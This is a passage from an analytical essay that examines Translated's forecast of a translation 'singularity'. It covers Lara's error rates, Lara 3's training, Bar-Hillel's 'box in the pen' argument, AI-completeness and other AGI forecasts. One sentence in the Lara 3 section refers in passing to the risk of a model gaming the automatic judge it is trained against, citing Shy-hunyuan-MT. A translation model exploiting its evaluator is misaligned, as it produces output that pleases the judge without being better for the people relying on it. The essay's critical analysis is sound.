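The other test compared Lara with median professionals from Translated's network and with professionals from its top 1%. All of them translated the same chats, customer reviews and product descriptions, the humans without machine translation. Reviewers then marked the errors without knowing whose work they were reading. Translated didn't report how many words, texts or reviewers the test included. At the launch, Translated's *The Power of Languages* (2024) put Lara's error rate at 2.4 per thousand words, which presumably comes from this test.

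That would be a very low error count on the scale Translated used in 2022. It is about a twentieth of the 50 errors in ordinary machine translation, and half of the five that remained after two professionals had corrected a text in turn.

Yet the company claimed only that Lara made fewer errors than the median professional and was approaching the best ones. If so, the best must have made fewer than Lara's 2.4 errors on the new count, compared with ten for a top translator's corrected text in 2022. It is much more likely that the counts aren't comparable than that top translators became at least four times more accurate in two years. The texts may have been easier, or the reviewers may have marked only more serious errors. Translated's chart also suggests that the counts differ, since its scale seems to end at 12 errors per thousand words but still includes a "typical machine translation system".

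The 65% and the 2.4 errors per thousand words are also hard to reconcile. If the average sentence has 20 words, that error rate would put an error in roughly one sentence in 20, but in the other test Lara's translations failed in seven cases out of 20. Different texts or reviewers who rejected sentences for clumsy style could explain part of the gap. The 65% still matters more for a customer with financial or technical documents.

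The forecast failed. At ai-PULSE in December 2025, the month of the deadline, Trombetti put the date back to the early 2030s.

### Lara 3 and the missing measurement

Translated released Lara 3, the third generation of the model, to selected partners on 30 July 2026. According to Translated's *Introducing Lara 3* (2026), earlier models learned to imitate reference translations, while Lara 3 also produces several versions of a sentence and learns from how an automatic judge, based on the work of professional reviewers, evaluates them. Training against an automatic judge carries the risk seen with Shy-hunyuan-MT. Translated addressed that risk properly by having professional translators compare the results blind.

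On texts from WMT 2025, those translators preferred Lara 3 to the general models Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol by a small margin, and to Google and DeepL by a clear one. The company also reports that Lara 3 won in all 21 language pairs of its own test on business content. Translated (2026) adds that Lara 3 translates 23 times as many characters per second as Fable 5, and 3.75 times as many characters for the same money.

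All these comparisons are with other AI systems. Neither announcement mentions the singularity, editing times, errors per thousand words or a comparison with human translators, although the launch of the first Lara featured nearly all of them. Translated offers a slower reasoning mode that "cuts errors nearly in half", so the standard mode evidently still makes avoidable errors. If Lara 3 is the model that Trombetti said in the Pulse 2.0 interview he expected to match a colleague's work, Translated didn't say at the launch that it had. The company doesn't appear to have announced the singularity.

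Trombetti gave two definitions in 2022, and the internal one has come closer to being met. It allows up to five minor errors per thousand words, and Lara's reported rate is 2.4, though it is doubtful that the reviewers counted the same kinds of error. The definition also limits delivery time and price. It is unclear whether Lara meets those limits, because the Lara 3 announcements compare its speed and cost only with those of rival models.

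The main definition, equal checking time for human and machine translations, remains untested. Timings from WMT's evaluators give some support to the one-second target that Translated attached to it. In the 14 language pairs for which Kocmi and colleagues give timings, evaluators averaged between 0.3 and 1.5 seconds per source word, with a median just under one second. But they marked errors without fixing them, and the averages mix human and machine translations.

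In 2024, Translated had professionals review translations of the same texts by Lara and by its best translators, without telling them which were which. The study would have properly tested Trombetti's claim if the reviewers had also corrected the errors and Translated had published how long they took.

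## Whether human-level translation would mean general intelligence

If Translated published the missing checking times, and they showed that professionals spend no longer checking a machine's translation than a colleague's, that would settle the forecast about translation. It would be evidence about AI as a whole only if a machine needs general intelligence to translate as well as a person. This idea is much older than Translated, and there is a good argument for it, but the argument is about a harder kind of translation than the kind the company's graph covers.

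### The box in the pen

The classic argument comes from the Israeli philosopher Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*. He imagined a short passage about a boy called Little John, who looks for his toy box and finds it. The passage includes the sentence "The box was in the pen." "Pen" can mean a writing instrument or an enclosure for small children, and most languages have different words for the two, so a translator has to choose. Any competent reader chooses the playpen without thinking. The grammar allows both readings, so the reader relies on knowing that a toy box fits into a playpen but not into a writing pen.

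Bar-Hillel was arguing against Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum prompted much of the early research on machine translation. Weaver thought a machine could work out a word's meaning from enough of the words on either side of it. Bar-Hillel replied that this works only for intelligent readers, who already know things about the world. A program that relies on neighbouring words would correctly choose the writing pen in "The pen was in the inkstand", but would also choose it, wrongly, in "The inkstand was in the pen".

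Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually answered that someone should give the machine the missing knowledge. He called this "utterly chimerical", since the machine would need a universal encyclopedia, and even that wouldn't be enough. Anyone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on without end. People infer such facts when they need them, but nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine infer them in the same circumstances.

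Language models have since picked up much of this knowledge from text, without anyone writing the encyclopedia. Weaver was therefore closer to the truth than Bar-Hillel allowed, although the billions of words in the training data help more than the few around "pen".

Bar-Hillel also admitted that he did not know how common such sentences were, and that a whole article might not contain one. He concluded only that a service claiming human quality would still need a post-editor for the exceptions. Bar-Hillel (1962) was more pessimistic, and wrote that unaided machines "will never approach" the quality of qualified translators, even on scientific texts. In 1960 he had warned against the "80% fallacy", the belief that the last fifth of a problem takes only a quarter of the effort spent on the rest. He expected it to take many times that effort, with a few percent forever out of reach, so the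 straight line on Translated's graph would have surprised him even more than it surprised the company.

### From hard sentences to "AI-complete"

Bar-Hillel argued that translation requires knowledge and inference, but not that a machine able to translate could do everything else too. That stronger idea got a name in the 1980s, when the computer scientist Fanya Montalvo coined "AI-complete" by analogy with "NP-complete", a term from computational complexity theory. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. An NP-complete problem is a problem in NP to which all the others can be converted, so a fast method for solving it would also solve the others quickly. Likewise, solving an AI-complete problem would mean solving all of AI.

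Most people use the term loosely to mean that a problem is extremely hard. According to LessWrong, a forum about AI and reasoning, they often apply it to machine translation because understanding arbitrary language seems to require broad general knowledge.

In *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy* (2012), Yampolskiy tried to define "AI-complete" precisely. He imagined a "human oracle" that can do whatever any human mind can do. A problem is AI-complete if the oracle can solve it and a program can quickly convert every other problem the oracle can solve into a case of it. The Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation, qualifies because the examiner can ask anything. Chess doesn't qualify because a position on the board can't encode much information about anything else. Yampolskiy listed machine translation as a strong candidate but offered no proof, and he cited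 Wikipedia for the conjecture.

It does look possible, though, to turn questions into translation problems. The correct translation of a question is the same question in another language, but one can write a text in which translating an ambiguous word correctly requires answering the question, much as Bar-Hillel did. For example, "Anna chose 91 and her brother chose 97. The one who chose a prime number is a doctor." German normally has different words for a male and a female doctor, so the translator has to work out which number is prime. Since 91 is 7 times 13, the doctor is the brother. Somebody could write a similar text for any yes-or-no question, and get longer answers by asking many such questions in a row.

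A machine that flawlessly translated every possible text would therefore have to answer almost anything a person can. In that unlimited sense, it seems fair to call translation AI-complete. But presumably very few of Translated's customers send it texts that require such broad ability.

### Four steps from editing times to AGI

Translated and Trombetti argue along the same lines, though neither seems to use the term "AI-complete". Translated wrote that natural language requires more "accurate modeling of reality" than "any other narrow AI". The last phrase is odd, because it puts translation among the specialised abilities that people usually contrast with AGI. Trombetti went further in a podcast interview, Localization Today's *Translated’s DVPS* (2025). He said that solving language brings AGI closer, because a machine's representation of the world "needs to be perfect" before it can translate.

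Put in steps, the argument from the graph to AGI is this:

1. A machine needs general intelligence to translate as well as a human.
2. TTE measures how close machines are to translating as well as a human.
3. TTE will reach the human level before 2030.
4. So machines will have general intelligence, or come close to it, by about 2030.

The argument uses "as well as a human" in two senses. Translating as well as a human plausibly requires general intelligence if it means translating any text, including one made difficult on purpose. But TTE is an average over ordinary commercial sentences in six well-served languages, and the ten-second cut-off may remove the sentences that demand the most intelligence.

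An average would hide those sentences even without the cut-off. Suppose one sentence in 200 requires reasoning the machine can't do and takes ten seconds per word to repair, while the others take one second per word. The average would be 1.045 seconds per word, which would put the machine very close to the singularity on the graph even though it had failed on every sentence that required general intelligence.

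If a machine reaches the target and plainly isn't an AGI, then either the target was too low or translation isn't AI-complete. Something like this may already have happened. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro matched or beat human translations in ten language pairs, although some of those human translations were poor. Yet in November 2026 Shane Legg, a co-founder of Gemini's developer, Google DeepMind, still thought AGI was in the future. He put the chance of even a minimal version before 2028 at 65%, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026).

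Gemini is a general-purpose model, and its broad knowledge is probably part of the reason it translates well. But in Translated's own blind test, professionals slightly preferred Lara 3, which the company built for translation, to Claude Fable 5, a general-purpose model. If translation quality measured general intelligence, Lara 3 would be more intelligent than Claude Fable 5, which even Translated has not suggested.

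### Translation as a forerunner

Trombetti (2023) gave the labour committee of Italy's Chamber of Deputies a better argument, which doesn't depend on translation being equivalent to AGI. He said, more or less, that translation may be ahead of the rest of AI, so people who watch it can see what is coming in other areas.

The link between translation and modern AI has good historical support. In 2017, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and most of its rivals, and tested it mainly on translation. Trombetti emphasized this on SlatorPod, and in Translated's *Where AI Began* (2026) he said that translation is "where modern AI was born". Researchers in image recognition might dispute that, since neural networks had their breakthrough in that field some years earlier, but translation was certainly one of the birthplaces.

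Although translation and general AI share an origin, translation now draws on general AI at least as much as it contributes to it. In Translated's history of the field, published with Lara 3, the latest era begins in 2022, when companies started adapting large language models to translation.

If translation leads AI, the slowdown in editing times that Trombetti presented in December 2025 should have been followed by a slowdown elsewhere, but progress elsewhere sped up instead. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks that AI can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on its tasks, which are mostly in software. The length was about an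 hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

Trombetti could answer that AI's problems are easier to notice in translation than in other uses. Scaleway quotes him as saying that nobody notices a small hallucination in a language model, but "if you hallucinate in translation, you make everyone laugh". That may well be true of casual chatbot use, but it doesn't explain METR's results, because the tasks behind the 27-hour figure have answers that can be checked. A simpler explanation is that editing time can't fall much below the one second per word it takes to approve a perfect translation, so the curve has to flatten eventually, whatever happens in the rest of AI.

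### Other ways to date AGI

Kurzweil, whom Trombetti uses as a comparison, started from computing power. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he estimated that computers would need about 10 quadrillion calculations per second to match the human brain, and he expected human-level AI by 2029. This method is weak because nobody knows whether a given amount of computing is enough, or what software has to run on it. Trombetti avoids the problem by measuring results, but he has to show that results in translation are evidence about AGI.

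In June 2022 he also reasoned like Kurzweil. He compared the industry's computing power to a mouse's brain and concluded that the solution was still very far away.

Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 machine learning researchers for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). On average, the researchers gave AI an even chance of translating as well as an untrained bilingual person by 2024, and of outperforming humans at every task by about 2061. The translation forecast was reasonably good, while most forecasts now put AGI much sooner. Matching an untrained bilingual is easier than matching a top professional, but the 37-year gap between the two forecasts is still hard to reconcile with Translated's statement that many AI researchers consider solving translation the closest thing to AGI.

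METR's method is the most similar to Trombetti's, since both use skilled people's working time as a measure and look for a trend. METR's has the advantage that its tasks can keep getting longer, while Trombetti's is limited to sentences. But software, like translation, covers only part of human thought, and METR's trend can't be used to predict a date for AGI until someone decides how long a task an AGI should be able to complete.

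Demis Hassabis, another founder of DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years, as The Free Press Journal reported in *'It's Soon'* (2026). He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and has proposed testing whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could come up with general relativity.

Hassabis's and Legg's forecasts for AGI are both close to the 2028 date implied by Translated's press release. This doesn't confirm Trombetti's method, because there is no sign that either man relied on translators' editing times, and neither was forecasting when machine translations would take no longer to edit than human ones. The forecasts have also moved in different directions: Hassabis said in October 2026 that he was "updating nearer and nearer", but Translated's projection had slipped to the early 2030s. Even if AGI does arrive in 2028, Translated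 will have been right about the year using a graph that measures editing time rather than general intelligence.

### Wealth from energy and work for translators

Trombetti expected the singularity to change much more than the translation business. He told MultiLingual that people have so far created wealth with their time, but afterwards will create it with the energy they put into machines. An hour of a linguist's work would produce billions of words instead of 500, because the machine would apply the linguist's lessons everywhere. Translators would become cultural mediators, and there would be ten times as much of that work.

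Trombetti was more worried when he spoke to the Italian parliament. He said the average earnings of his translators and employees had risen, but some people now earned three times as much as before and others half as much. He expected jobs to increase in markets where people would buy far more if the product became cheaper and faster, and to decrease in other markets. He asked Italy to invest in training and culture so that people could learn to use AI before others did.

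Trombetti told Localization Today that translation has enormous latent demand. Translated had forecast at least ten times as many requests for professional translation and a hundred times the demand for machine translation. If professional work grows tenfold and each word takes half as long, translators will have five times as many hours of work. Airbnb offers some support for his claim about demand. Humans translate only about 1% of its content, yet Trombetti told Slator that the Airbnb contract was probably the largest in the industry.

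But customers would have to keep paying for the human check. Trombetti told parliament that by the end of the decade almost no translator will be able to improve on the machine in the main languages. If he is right, most customers would seem to have little reason to pay, except where they need somebody to take responsibility for the text.

Trombetti's picture of the future also undermines the inference from human-level translation to AGI. He expects translators to still have work after the singularity because the machine, though better at language than any one person, won't deal with emotions and cultural differences as they do. A machine with general intelligence could also mediate between cultures, so the machine he describes has human-level translation without general intelligence.

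### Learning from experience

In 2025, Trombetti began to describe translation mainly as the field where AI's limits show first. He spoke about this at ai-PULSE, and the abstract of *Translation and the limits of autoregressive transformers* (Trombetti, 2025) calls language "the highest expression of human intelligence".

Trombetti had given Localization Today a good example that summer. The Italian phrase "Tre parole: non sei solo" literally means "Three words: you are not alone", but the English message has four words. A human translator notices this and changes the number. Trombetti said that language models always get it wrong, and that models which reason step by step correct it only by chance, because they can't count and translate at the same time. This is surely exaggerated, since such a model can write a draft, count the words and revise it. But translating the phrase, like translating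 Bar-Hillel's playpen example, takes more than knowing two languages.

He also thinks machines lack context. An actor who dubs a film watches the original actor's face and hears the background noise, while a translation engine usually gets only text. DVPS, the model that Translated is developing with about 70 researchers and a €29 million EU grant, is therefore meant to learn from images, sound and sensors as well.

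Trombetti considers it most important that machines learn from their own successes and failures. He argues that a machine that learns only from what people have already done can match humanity's collective knowledge but not exceed it. In *The Dawn of Experience in AI*, an essay for Translated's 2026 research report, he extends this argument to robots that act in the physical world. He wants developers to test such systems before release, as the makers of aircraft and medicines do. He also fears "the greatest monopoly in history". He proposes that no company should hold more than 25% of the market for foundation models, the large models on which other products are built, and that no company should make both foundation models and applications.

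Most researchers would call Lara 3's learning by doing, in which it practices with an automatic judge, reinforcement learning, though Trombetti told Localization Today that it was a different and totally new form of learning. Leading AI companies were already using reinforcement learning to train their reasoning models when he described the limits of imitating past human work, so AI training already involved more than imitation.

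This revises the 2022 claim without withdrawing it. In December 2025, Translated still presented reviewing effort as a way to measure "progress toward singularity in AI". In 2022, Trombetti based his forecast on extending the trend in editing times. By his later account, the date depends on abilities that somebody still has to build into a new design, and past editing times can't show how long that will take.

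In a 2026 interview with Pulse 2.0, Trombetti said of translation that "the challenge isn't technological anymore". This is hard to reconcile with his talk the previous December, unless Lara 3 had removed the obstacle in the meantime. If it had, human-level translation did not require general intelligence, only a better way of training a specialised translation model.
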